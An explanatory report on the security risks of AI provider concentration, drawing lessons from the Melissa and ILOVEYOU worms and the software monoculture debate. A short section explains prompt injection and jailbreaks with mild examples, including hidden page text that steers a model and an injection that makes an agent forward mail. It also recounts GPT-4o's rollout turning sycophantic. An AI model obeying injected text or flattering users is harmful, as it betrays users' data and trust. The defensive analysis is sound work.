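# Security risks of many users depending on a few AI platforms

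## Many users, few AI providers

Most people and businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) as an online service. A person types into a chat window, or a company's program sends a request over the internet, and the AI model runs on machines controlled by the company that offers the service, called the provider. The best-known providers are OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini. Because many users depend on a few providers, a single flaw, theft, government order or outage can affect a great many users at once, and an attacker who finds one way in may be able to use it against all of them.

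### Users and spending

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which covers an OpenAI briefing of 2 December 2026. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's* that the last 200 million users arrived within two months. Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, 350 million more than a year before, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). A monthly count includes people whom a weekly count would miss. Anthropic, which is far smaller on this measure, disclosed about 40 million customers, including both consumers and businesses, when it listed its shares in November.

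Business spending is divided differently. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, estimated in November that Anthropic takes 55% of what businesses spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, for a total of 95%. (An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and gets answers back.) Menlo's estimates for the year before were 40%, 27% and 21%, for a total of 88%. The three companies now take 69% of all business spending on using AI, including applications, up from 50%.

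Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Its report is based on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers that the polling firm Morning Consult ran in September, according to the Chinese journalist 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, polled 100 executives at large companies and instead found that OpenAI had about 56% of spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Each investor's survey puts a company it has invested in first, so the results call for some caution. But the samples also differ. Andreessen Horowitz asked only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and its respondents were still forecasting how 2026 would turn out.

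Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) give a third estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July report on insuring AI. They put the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at over 80%, but they describe it as a share of deployments in one place and of the market in another, so the figure is best treated as rough.

Payment records avoid the weaknesses of executive surveys. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices, found that 42.4% of businesses in its data paid Anthropic in June 2026 and 39.5% paid OpenAI, according to Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Only 5.8% of the businesses that spend on AI used platforms that offer hundreds of models, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's service. Of that group, 96.4% also used OpenAI or Anthropic.

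Spending figures probably overstate the concentration somewhat, because the leading models cost more. Menlo estimates that open-weight models account for 4% of American business spending on models but 19% of use, measured in tokens, the word fragments that providers bill by. At Vercel, which routes requests to many models, Anthropic had 65.1% of the spending in July 2026 but 30% of the tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. For security, usage may be the better measure, since a flaw in a cheap model can do as much damage as a flaw in an expensive one. Still, none of these estimates shows a market of many equal suppliers.

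### The layers beneath a chatbot

A chatbot is the visible part of several layers of technology, often belonging to different companies. When a traveller asks an airline's assistant about a refund, the application, which is the chat window and the airline's program behind it, receives the question. Connecting software looks up the booking and sends it with the question to a model, which writes the reply. All of this runs in a cloud, meaning computing that companies rent by the hour. The cloud consists of data centres, which are buildings full of machines that need power and cooling.

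The connecting software matters most for agents, which are AI models that act through tools, for example by reading files, running programs or sending messages. According to Menlo, agents already generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter is only one way to access AI models, and developers use it more than the general public does.

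Any of the layers can be concentrated, and the same companies do not always lead:

| Layer | Evidence of concentration |
| --- | --- |
| Application | Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that could leak customer records and affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product |
| Model | Menlo's 95% of API spending for three companies |
| Connecting software | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supply the main agent platform at 68% of companies in an August survey |
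| Cloud and data centre | Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing, storage and networking that agents use, according to Trout and colleagues |

In the August survey (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*), 33% of the 162 companies that named a main platform chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic, although Anthropic leads Menlo's table for models. So a business can buy its model from one company and depend just as heavily on another for the software around it.

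A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops or compromises everything that depends on it. Customers know about this risk at the model layer, and Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep a second provider ready. The backup helps if one provider's service stops, but much less if both providers rent machines in the same cloud region and the region goes down. Engineers call such an outage a common cause, meaning an event that makes several supposedly separate systems fail together.

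### Centralisation and monoculture

Concentration can mean either centralisation or monoculture. Centralisation means that many users share one service, which its owner can change, repair or stop for all of them at once. Monoculture means that many separate systems share a design, so a flaw in that design is present in all of them.

A software monoculture and central operation can occur separately. Office software in 2000 was a monoculture that nobody operated centrally. Many companies ran the same Microsoft programs for mail and documents, but each ran its own copies on its own computers. Microsoft could publish a repair but could not install it for everyone, so customers who did nothing kept the flaw. Open-weight models are in much the same position once people have downloaded them. Web hosting is the opposite case. The sites a company hosts may have nothing in common except the machines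 they run on, so a power failure takes them all down, but a programming mistake in one site does not affect the others.

AI providers can often change a service for all its users at once. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a model then in wide use, to make it more flattering and agreeable. Many users found it sycophantic, to the point of reinforcing people's delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the change a week later, as Trout and colleagues recount. Users didn't have to install anything for the change or its reversal to take effect. An intruder with OpenAI's powers, or a government with authority over the company, could use the same control to change the service for everyone.

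The people who can repair a fault are therefore mostly not the people it harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, most much broader than security. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

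A customer who divides work between two providers is less exposed to centralisation, but may still be exposed to monoculture. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that many agents are likely to run on a few similar models and share their security weaknesses, because only well-funded companies can afford to build the most capable models. Developers also train on heavily overlapping collections of text, and sometimes on text that other models wrote, which could make the models even more similar. This argument is based on how companies build models, not on measurements of how often two models fail in the same way.

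### The International AI Safety Report on single points of failure

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, so one vulnerability can harm several sectors at once. The report adds that models from different developers may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

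They also explain why this is hard to manage. Neither the developer nor a regulator can easily see everything that people use a model for, so nobody can test it for all those uses before release. Fixing it after release is also difficult, because fixes disrupt customers' operations. The GPT-4o episode fits this only in part, since OpenAI ran the service and was able to reverse the change quickly. But a hurried change affects every user of the model, including hospitals and banks, and some of them will have built procedures around the old behaviour.

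Bengio and colleagues describe what can happen but give no probability for it. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), helps explain why. Its section on market concentration and single points of failure found little research on predicting or mitigating such failures, and no reliable method for working out how a failure would spread through interconnected systems.

### What a provider holds

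Security specialists sort harms by which of three properties an attack damages. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read data. Integrity means that only people with permission can change data or systems, so that the data stays accurate and the systems do what their owner intends. Availability means that data and systems are usable when people need them. An attacker has reason to target all three at an AI provider.

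| What the provider holds | What an attacker could do with it | Property at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | Read what users have confided about their health, work or legal troubles | Confidentiality |
| Connected files and mailboxes | Read them and, where the permission allows, alter files or send mail in the user's name | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Customers' access keys | Pose as the customer, run up the bill and use up the customer's allowance | All three |
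| Model weights | Run a private copy without the provider's monitoring, and search it for weaknesses | Confidentiality |
| Influence over answers | Alter the advice or computer code that many users receive | Integrity |

An access key is a secret string of characters that a customer's program sends to prove whose account it is using. Anyone who copies the key can send it too. Model weights are the numbers, or parameters, that training produces and that determine how a model responds. They are among the most valuable things a commercial provider owns, and a thief could run them for as long as suitable machines were available, whatever the provider did afterwards. An attacker or an accident can also make the service unavailable without anything being stolen.

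Agents are adding to the second and third rows of the table. According to Mediasat, OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, watch a user's email and calendar in connected Google, Microsoft or iCloud accounts. With permission, they sign in to other websites using passwords from 1Password or ChatGPT's built-in password manager. They can also pay for purchases, but the user has to confirm each payment. OpenAI has switched dots on by default in ChatGPT's version for large organisations. A break-in at a chatbot company used to expose mainly what people had typed, but with these permissions it could expose accounts at companies that have no dealings with the provider.

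### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Attackers do not always need to break in. Some attacks work through the text that a model takes in.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a recipe page contains white text on a white background that tells any AI model to end its answer with a joke about penguins. A user who asks for a summary of the recipe gets the summary and the joke. This works because the model receives the user's request and the page together as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions are the user's.

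A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore the safety limits its developer set. If a developer has trained a chatbot never to swear, a user might ask it for a scene with a foul-mouthed pirate, and the chatbot might swear in the pirate's voice.

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who knowingly works against the developer's limits, while a prompt injection is an attack on the user by a stranger who wrote the web page, email or document the AI is reading. The user usually sees nothing unusual. If the AI is a chatbot that only writes summaries, the injection can do little worse than mislead the user, but it can make an agent with access to a mailbox forward the mail.

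## The Melissa and ILOVEYOU email worms

The email worms Melissa, which appeared in March 1999, and ILOVEYOU, which appeared in May 2000, both spread through the office software monoculture. A worm is a program that copies itself from one system or document to the next. People at the time often called these two viruses, and the terms overlap. Each arrived as an attachment, usually from someone the recipient knew, and used Microsoft's mail program, Outlook, to send itself to others.

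### Melissa, March 1999

Melissa was a macro, a small program stored inside a document, in this case a Microsoft Word file. Offices use macros to automate repetitive tasks. David L. Smith, a programmer in New Jersey, wrote Melissa and released it by posting one infected document to a sex-themed internet discussion group from a stolen America Online account. The post led readers to hope for passwords to pornographic sites, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002).

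The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects reports of security problems and publishes warnings about them, heard of Melissa on the afternoon of Friday 26 March. In its advisory CA-1999-04, CERT/CC (1999) described what happened when a user opened the document with macros enabled:

1. The macro lowered Word's security settings, so that Word would run later macros without a warning.
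2. It looked for a mark that an earlier run would have left on the computer. If there was none, it mailed the document to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book that the user could read.
3. It left the mark, which kept it from sending again in the same session.
4. It copied itself into Word's standard template, the file on which Word bases new documents, so every document the user then wrote carried the macro too.

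An entry in an address book could be a mailing list, so 50 messages could reach far more than 50 people. The fourth step could also leak secrets. If a user gave a colleague one of their own documents that had been infected, the colleague's computer would mail it out, even if it was confidential. In 2026, Word documents again carried self-copying instructions, this time for Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot.

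Melissa could send email only from a computer with Outlook installed, although the user could read mail in another program. A Macintosh could store the infected document but could not mail it.

By Monday 29 March, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers at over 300 organisations, according to *Information Security* (1999), testimony by the US General Accounting Office. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. Macro viruses were already familiar, with more than 1,000 variants by 1998, but a CERT/CC FAQ (1999) identified Melissa's speed as new. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Melissa also reached Microsoft, which limited its own email. Melissa did no reported permanent damage to computers, and most of the harm came from the volume of mail, which overloaded servers and forced organisations to shut them down.

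### ILOVEYOU, May 2000

ILOVEYOU came from the Philippines, according to Science News, and was first reported in Asia on 4 May 2000. Its attachment looked like a text file containing a love letter but was a script, a short program that Windows runs when the user double-clicks it.

The ILOVEYOU script mailed itself to every entry in the victim's Outlook address books, according to advisory CA-2000-04 (CERT/CC, 2000). It also replaced certain types of file with copies of itself, on the computer's own disks and on shared network drives. A colleague who opened one of those copies started the worm again. Because the script overwrote the original files instead of deleting them, they were difficult and sometimes impossible to recover. Users of a popular chat program could also pass the worm to people who joined the same chat channels.

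ILOVEYOU tried to install a program that stole passwords, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), but the internet accounts meant to collect them were reportedly disabled early in the attack.

By 6 p.m. on the first day of the ILOVEYOU outbreak, CERT/CC had over 400 reports covering more than 420,000 machines. GAO's *Information Security* (2000) gives two reasons why ILOVEYOU spread faster than Melissa: it arrived during the working week, while Melissa arrived just before a weekend, and it emailed itself to every entry in a victim's address book instead of only 50. The Veterans Health Administration had received 7 million ILOVEYOU messages by 10 May, compared with 750,000 messages during the Melissa outbreak.

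### Shared features

Neither worm depended on a newly discovered programming error. CERT/CC knew of no new vulnerability that Melissa exploited, and ILOVEYOU worked mainly through functions that Microsoft had built in on purpose. Both worms were possible because a great many computers and their users had four features in common.

The first was Outlook, which let other programs read its address book and send mail without asking the user. Companies had written a good deal of their own software that relied on this ability. Microsoft Office, which included Outlook, took an estimated 89% of office-suite revenue in 1997, according to GAO. This suggests that mail from one Outlook user had a good chance of reaching another, although revenue share doesn't directly measure how many computers ran the software.

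ILOVEYOU needed a Windows component called Windows Scripting Host, and the scripting language it used came with Windows 2000, according to Nextgov's *How the 'love' virus works* (2000). Most people never wrote a script, but their computers could run one. Word's handling of macros was somewhat safer because it could warn users before running them. The US Department of Energy rated the risk of damage from Melissa as low partly because it expected Word to alert most of its staff. But users could still choose to run the macro, and the message appeared to come from a colleague.

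By default, Windows also hid the endings of file names for known file types. The ending determines how Windows opens a file, so a .txt file opens as text and a .vbs file runs as a script. The ILOVEYOU attachment's name ended in .TXT.vbs, so many users saw only .TXT and took it for harmless text. This was the first major attack to use the trick, according to CERT/CC's *Exploitation of Hidden File Extensions* (2000), and other malicious programs soon copied it. Some endings stayed hidden even if a user told Windows to display them.

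Both worms exploited trust in known senders. The usual advice to avoid attachments from strangers helped little, because the mail actually came from an acquaintance's computer. CERT/CC therefore advised people not to run emailed code, whoever sent it, unless they knew first-hand where it came from.

Because the targets had so much in common, the worms did not have to be sophisticated. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, told Congress that they had required very little technical skill and were trivial to copy. In *Risks in Our Information Infrastructures*, Neumann (2000) warned of "a serious risk in monocultures", three years before a report on Microsoft's dominance made the idea a subject of public dispute. He also saw a danger in the opposite extreme, a collection of systems that cannot work together.

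### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure how well a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of new infections caused by each infection. The same measure works for worms. A worm with a number above one grows, and a worm with a number below one dies out. For an email worm, the reproduction number is the product of three quantities:

reproduction number = messages sent × share of recipients with the same software × share of those who open the attachment

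Suppose an infected computer sends 50 messages, 60% of them reach people with the same software, and 5% of those 30 people open the attachment. Each infection then causes 1.5 more, and a worm that starts on one computer infects more than 100,000 after 26 rounds. Now suppose only 20% of the recipients have that software. The messages reach 10 people who could become infected, and each infection causes only 0.5 more. If 100 computers are infected initially, they infect 50 others, which infect 25, and the outbreak ends at about 200 infected computers.

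The worm is the same in both cases. What differs is how many people use the software it needs, and with these figures the dividing line is 40%. The other two quantities matter just as much, as some further invented cases show:

| Case | Messages sent | Same software | Open the attachment | Reproduction number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First example | 50 | 60% | 5% | 1.5 |
| Fewer people share the software | 50 | 20% | 5% | 0.5 |
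| Fewer share it, but the worm mails all 200 contacts | 200 | 20% | 5% | 2 |
| Most users are wary of attachments | 50 | 60% | 1% | 0.3 |
| Users are wary, but the worm mails all 200 contacts | 200 | 60% | 1% | 1.2 |

The change from 50 addresses to the whole address book therefore made the worm faster and also meant it could spread among people who use quite a mixture of software. For a user with 200 contacts, the change lowers the dividing line from 40% to 10%. It can also cancel out the benefit of training users, although training does help. Staff at the Department of Commerce, the Department of Justice and the Bureau of the Public Debt received many infected messages but opened few of them. According to GAO, officials credited programmes that had taught staff to be suspicious.

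The U.S. Department of Justice said that each computer infected with Melissa could infect 50 more. That figure is closer to a maximum than an average, because it assumes that every recipient has the right software and opens the document. The number of new infections from each computer also falls as a worm spreads, because colleagues share many contacts and more of the messages go to computers that already have the worm.

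A reproduction number does not measure how fast a worm spreads. Twenty-six rounds may take weeks if people open their mail the next morning, but only a day or so if they are all at their desks.

### Damage estimates

By 8 May, CERT/CC had received reports of ILOVEYOU affecting more than 500,000 systems at over 650 sites. The count includes only organisations that chose to report, so the true total was probably higher. The worm got into at least 14 US federal agencies, and it also reached the British Parliament, Belgium's banking system, and companies such as AT&T and Ford. It disrupted email in parts of the Department of Health and Human Services for as long as six days.

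The cost is much less certain. When Smith pleaded guilty, he acknowledged that Melissa had caused more than $80 million in damage. The court sentenced him to 20 months in prison and a $5,000 fine. The Irish Times' *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for 20 months* reported the same sentence but put the damage at an estimated $1.2 billion, about fifteen times as much. Neither figure is a firm measurement, since the higher one is an estimate and the lower one comes from a plea agreement.

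Early estimates of ILOVEYOU's worldwide damage ran from $100 million to more than $10 billion, and GAO told the Senate that it had no basis for judging the total. Lost productivity and lost business are hard to measure, and companies seldom disclose all their losses. Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* later gave a figure of $8.75 billion, which looks more exact than it is. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Computer Economics added the cost of cleaning systems and restoring files to the value of lost working time. Its $2.6 billion estimate for the Code Red worm of 2001 included about $1.5 billion for lost productivity and the effect on customers.

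The hours that agencies spent recovering from ILOVEYOU are better evidence, and they varied so much that multiplying an average cost by the number of victims is risky. The Department of Labor needed over 2,800 hours of staff and contractor time, while the Veterans Health Administration, which received 7 million of the messages, needed about 240.

### Microsoft's changes to Outlook

During the outbreaks, organisations protected themselves mostly by filtering mail and updating antivirus software. Filters that deleted messages with a known subject line were easy to set up but failed once somebody changed the subject. At least 14 versions of ILOVEYOU appeared within days, and they got past filters that had stopped the original. At some agencies the filters also deleted warnings about the worm because the warnings contained its name.

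A more lasting defence had to change what Outlook allowed. Microsoft (2000) announced the Outlook Email Security Update on 15 May, eleven days after ILOVEYOU appeared. It made three changes:

- Outlook would no longer let users open attachments of types that can run as programs, including scripts like the one in ILOVEYOU.
- When another program tried to read the address book or send mail, Outlook would ask the user for permission. Microsoft called this the Object Model Guard.
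- Outlook would treat incoming mail as coming from a restricted zone, where most scripts inside a message could not run automatically.

Both measures lower the worm's reproduction number. Blocking attachments brings the share of people who open a dangerous script close to zero, and the permission prompt reduces the number of messages sent. The prompt mattered more against a worm like Melissa, because the update did not block ordinary Word documents, which offices exchange all day. A user could still click "yes" or forward an infected file by hand.

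To add these protections, Microsoft had to remove or restrict functions that customers used, because the worms depended on the same ones. Patched copies of Outlook hid the blocked attachments, so users could not save them to disk, according to ITPro Today's *Outlook Tips and Techniques* (2000). Other companies' programs that sent mail through Outlook now triggered the prompt. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Releases Love Bug Fix* (2000) suggested that the fix might end up affecting users more than the worms had.

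Technologizer's *Hide File Extensions, Invite Hackers?* (2009) quoted a complaint from the security firm F-Secure that Windows still hid file extensions in XP and Vista, and that virus writers still used this to disguise programs as documents.

### Repair by each owner

Microsoft had promised the Outlook security update for the week of 22 May but released it on 7 June, according to its support article *OL98*. Users had to find the update on a website and download it. Owners of Outlook 2000 first had to install another update, Service Release 1. Nearly a million customers had downloaded Service Release 1 in its first eight weeks, but Outlook had millions of users. In July, the security update was still not available for Outlook 97.

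According to Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook*, the later editions, Outlook 2002 and 2003, blocked attachments and asked for permission by default, and up-to-date versions blocked 71 file types. These defaults did not protect people who kept an older edition and never downloaded the update. A safer default in a new product can take years to reach users, because they have to buy the product first.

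Antivirus software had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Parts of the US Treasury had no automatic way to distribute the new virus definitions, so they had to do it by hand. The Department of Agriculture could not get its update until after 1 p.m. on the day of the outbreak, partly because it was competing with the supplier's other customers around the world.

Two later worms spread without any human action, which left owners even less time to respond. Code Red, in July 2001, used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Each infected machine tried random internet addresses until it found others with the flaw. Moore, Shannon and Brown reported in *Code-Red* that the worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Slammer spread the same way in January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It doubled in size every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with about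 37 minutes for Code Red, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. It reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and its traffic disrupted cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. Many network operators began blocking it within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Diversity is a weaker defence against these worms because they can keep trying addresses after an email worm would have run out, so having fewer machines with the flaw may only slow them down. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) calculated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that such a worm could infect a population of just 20,000 machines in under an hour, which makes less popular software worth attacking too.

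Microsoft had published a patch for the Code Red flaw more than three weeks before the main outbreak, and Moore and colleagues measured how slowly owners installed it. Every day they tested 10,000 randomly chosen machines that Code Red had infected. In the last week of July, while the news media warned that the worm would return on 1 August, the number of patched machines rose by only 1.5% a day on average. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after the worm had returned. By 14 August, owners had patched about 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 13% in China.

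This seems to be partly because many owners did not know they had anything to repair. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, as people switched off their computers. Companies do not usually switch off their web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers running web server software without their users' knowledge.

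Automatic updates removed much of this dependence on the owner. Microsoft introduced them in Windows in 2000, and in 2004 it used a major update to Windows XP to urge users to turn them on. A computer that installs fixes by itself is safer even if its owner has never heard of the flaw. Automatic updates also give Microsoft some of the central control that AI providers have over their services.

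## The dispute over software monoculture since 2003

In September 2003 *CyberInsecurity*, a report by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), blamed Microsoft's dominance for much of the internet's weakness. It argued that when nearly all computers run the same operating system, one attack can disable them all. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had often criticised Microsoft, published the report. A day later the lead author, Daniel Geer, was no longer chief technology officer of @Stake, a security firm that did business with Microsoft. Both companies denied that Microsoft had anything to do with his departure, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

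### The case against uniformity

Geer and colleagues thought that two kinds of attack could harm a whole society. The first strikes something unique and indispensable, such as the computers that control flights at an airport. A country can protect such a target if it spends enough. The second is a cascade failure, in which each compromised computer attacks others. Worms such as Slammer could spread this way because their writers had to guess very little about the computers they would reach.

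Geer and colleagues wrote that the only protection against a cascade is to use more than one kind of computer. A spare is the usual protection against a chance breakdown, because two machines rarely break down by chance at the same moment. This is why a hospital with a backup generator can keep its lights on when the main supply fails. But a spare computer with the same flaw as the first is vulnerable to the same attack.

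"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" cited one estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, and another that put its share above 97%. It also accused Microsoft of tying its operating system, browser and Office programs together so tightly that competitors could not replace any one of them, which kept customers from leaving and made the software more complex. It assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, so if Windows had four to six times as much code as its competitors, it should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This is probably the report's weakest step, since it relies on a rule of thumb instead of a count of flaws.

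Microsoft had issued 39 patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days. Ordinary users often did not understand the patches, and operators of critical systems feared a patch would break something, so both groups left flaws unpatched.

Geer and colleagues wanted Microsoft to publish the specifications that competitors needed and to offer Office on other operating systems. They opposed splitting it into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would create two monopolies. They also proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. They believed this cap would remove the problem, although a single flaw could still disable half an industry. The cap may also have been too high, because *The Evolution of Security*, Geer's 2007 article in ACM Queue, cited a George Mason University simulation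 in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike.

The argument applies to any supplier, not only Microsoft. *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* (Olavsrud, 2003) reports that Geer said an all-Linux monoculture would be just as bad.

### The cost of diversity

*Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a magazine exchange, set out the main economic objection to software diversity. Dave Aucsmith pointed out that companies standardise their computers because it makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain. A company that writes its own programs would have to rewrite them for each operating system it used. Aucsmith added that airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as they can just because a design fault might ground one of them. He also pointed out that computers already differ in their defences, such as antivirus software and firewalls.

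The airline comparison works for a single airline but less well for the whole industry. If a design fault grounds an airline's only type of aircraft, its passengers can fly with a competitor, unless every competitor has bought the same type. A decision to standardise can therefore be sensible for each company and still add to a risk that falls on everybody, which is why Geer and colleagues looked to governments to act.

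After Slammer disrupted Continental Airlines' operations in 2003, the airline's information security director, Andre Gold, considered running several operating systems so that some computers would keep working in the next attack. He told eWeek, in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, that the decision depended on cost, because each system would need its own specialist staff.

Other critics said that diversity might not improve security. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, argued that a company with several operating systems has to deal with the flaws of all of them. Olavsrud reported that 16 of the 29 security advisories CERT/CC issued in the previous year involved Linux or other open-source products. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) similarly argued that diversity gives staff more vulnerabilities to monitor.

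This objection applies more strongly to intruders than to worms. If half of a company's computers run Windows and half run Linux, a worm that needs a Windows flaw can infect only half of them. But the second system gives an intruder who wants the customer database an extra way in, and after entering through either system, the intruder may reach the rest over the company's own network.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later accepted much of this criticism. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still called monoculture dangerous but found three flaws in the original analysis. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their settings, patches and surrounding networks, so the Storm worm infected only one to ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity requires money and expertise, and one system locked down by experts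 is far safer than two set up by less expert staff. Third, two or three varieties of software give little protection compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato in South America.

In a 2004 debate with Geer, Microsoft's chief security strategist, Scott Charney, argued that operating systems would have to come in millions of varieties, not two, to make a difference. He noted that the Slammer worm infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic slowed the network for others. His argument is fair for congestion, which also harms people whose computers are safe. It is less convincing for theft or destruction of data, because a computer without the flaw is unaffected.

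Governments may have reason to choose differently from companies. In *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, Rosenzweig (2021) thought the risk manageable for most organisations but not for systems that support national defence. He cited a study that put Microsoft's share of the US government's office productivity software at 85%. He wanted agencies to buy from at least two suppliers, and disclosed that his consulting firm had past and present clients with an interest in the issue.

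### Bad settings and bad code

The US Air Force asked for advice in 2007, when it was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported the conclusions of a workshop of specialists. They found that the answer depends on the kind of attack:

| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of making all computers alike |
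| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration attack | Mistakes in how somebody set up the computer | Helps, because experts can prepare one safe setup for everyone |
| Technology attack | Mistakes in the software itself | Harms, because every computer has the same mistake |
| Trust attack | One computer's trust in another | Needs a separate defence, and diversity can make it worse by adding weak computers to a trusted group |

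Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead, because the specialists believed configuration attacks were the most common. They had no data to confirm this, and they expected attackers to move on to technology attacks once the easy mistakes were gone.

To prepare for that, they recommended artificial diversity, which means making copies of the same program differ in ways that users never notice. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at random positions in memory. An attack that relies on something being at a particular position then usually fails. Geer described Microsoft's adoption of the technique as vindication. The technique keeps many of the savings of a uniform system, but a failed attack often crashes the program, so the owner may lose the service instead of the data. It also does not help against prompt injection, which does not depend on where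 a program keeps its data.

The workshop report also warned about putting many servers on shared machines. Specialists can watch the servers more closely when they are together, but the software that separates them becomes a single point of failure. An intruder who takes over that software controls every server on the machine.

### Average losses and worst cases

Geer restated the case in 2007 as a trade-off. A company may be able to manage all its computers automatically if they are alike, but no single infection can destroy them all if they are all different. Geer also argued that the best number of security failures is greater than zero, because preventing the last few costs more than the damage they do.

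A simple example shows what diversity does and does not change. Suppose there are 1,000 organisations, and each platform they might use has a 10% chance every year of a ruinous flaw that hits everyone on it. If all 1,000 use one platform, 100 are hit per year on average, but in practice either nobody is hit or everybody is. Now suppose they divide equally among four platforms whose flaws are independent:

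| Platforms with a ruinous flaw | Organisations hit | Chance in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 65.61% |
| One | 250 | 29.16% |
| Two | 500 | 4.86% |
| Three | 750 | 0.36% |
| All four | 1,000 | 0.01% |

The average number hit is still 100. Diversity has cut the chance that all 1,000 are hit from 10% to 0.01%, but raised the chance that at least some are hit from 10% to 34%. Even two platforms would reduce the chance that all are hit to 1%, so Schneier's remark that two is little better than one seems too pessimistic about the worst case.

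Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how harm grows with the number of victims. Ambulances can take patients elsewhere if one hospital in a city loses its records system, but not if every hospital does. An organisation that cares only about its own losses has less reason to pay for diversity, because its chance of being hit is 10% either way.

The low chance of total failure also depends on the four flaws being independent. If all four platforms contain the same component, and that component has a 2% chance of a ruinous flaw, the chance that everyone is hit is about 2%, which is 200 times the figure in the table. It is therefore important to measure how often an attack on one company's AI model also works on another's.

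### The 2020 study of market concentration

Geer returned to the subject with Jardine and Leverett in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (2020). They treat risk as the product of three quantities: the chance that somebody attacks an organisation, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. They then examine how market concentration affects each one.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four equal companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a market above 2,500 counts as very concentrated. Menlo Ventures' estimates of business spending on model APIs give a score of at least 4,067 for 2026 (55² + 31² + 9²), up from at least 2,770 the year before. Squaring gives the largest companies extra weight, so the index rises when a leader pulls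 ahead. But the index doesn't measure how similar the companies' products are, so four equal companies score 2,500 even if all their products contain the same flawed component.

Attackers favor large platforms, which offer the most reward, so users of smaller ones may be safer simply because fewer people try to attack them.

Concentration's effect on an attack's chance of success is less clear. A large email service sees more spam and can learn to block it sooner, and specialists usually defend a system better than a small business can. But a large provider also has to withstand many more attacks. If it has a 99.9% chance of repelling each one, its chance of repelling them all falls below 1% after about 4,600 attacks.

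Geer, Jardine and Leverett use this to work out when a small business should hand its security to a large provider. Suppose the business repels 75% of attacks by itself. If it expects one attack, it is better off with the provider as long as the provider faces no more than 287 attacks in the same period, because a provider that repels 99.9% of attacks has about a 75% chance of repelling all 287. If the business expects two attacks, its own chance of repelling both is 56%, and the limit rises to about 575.

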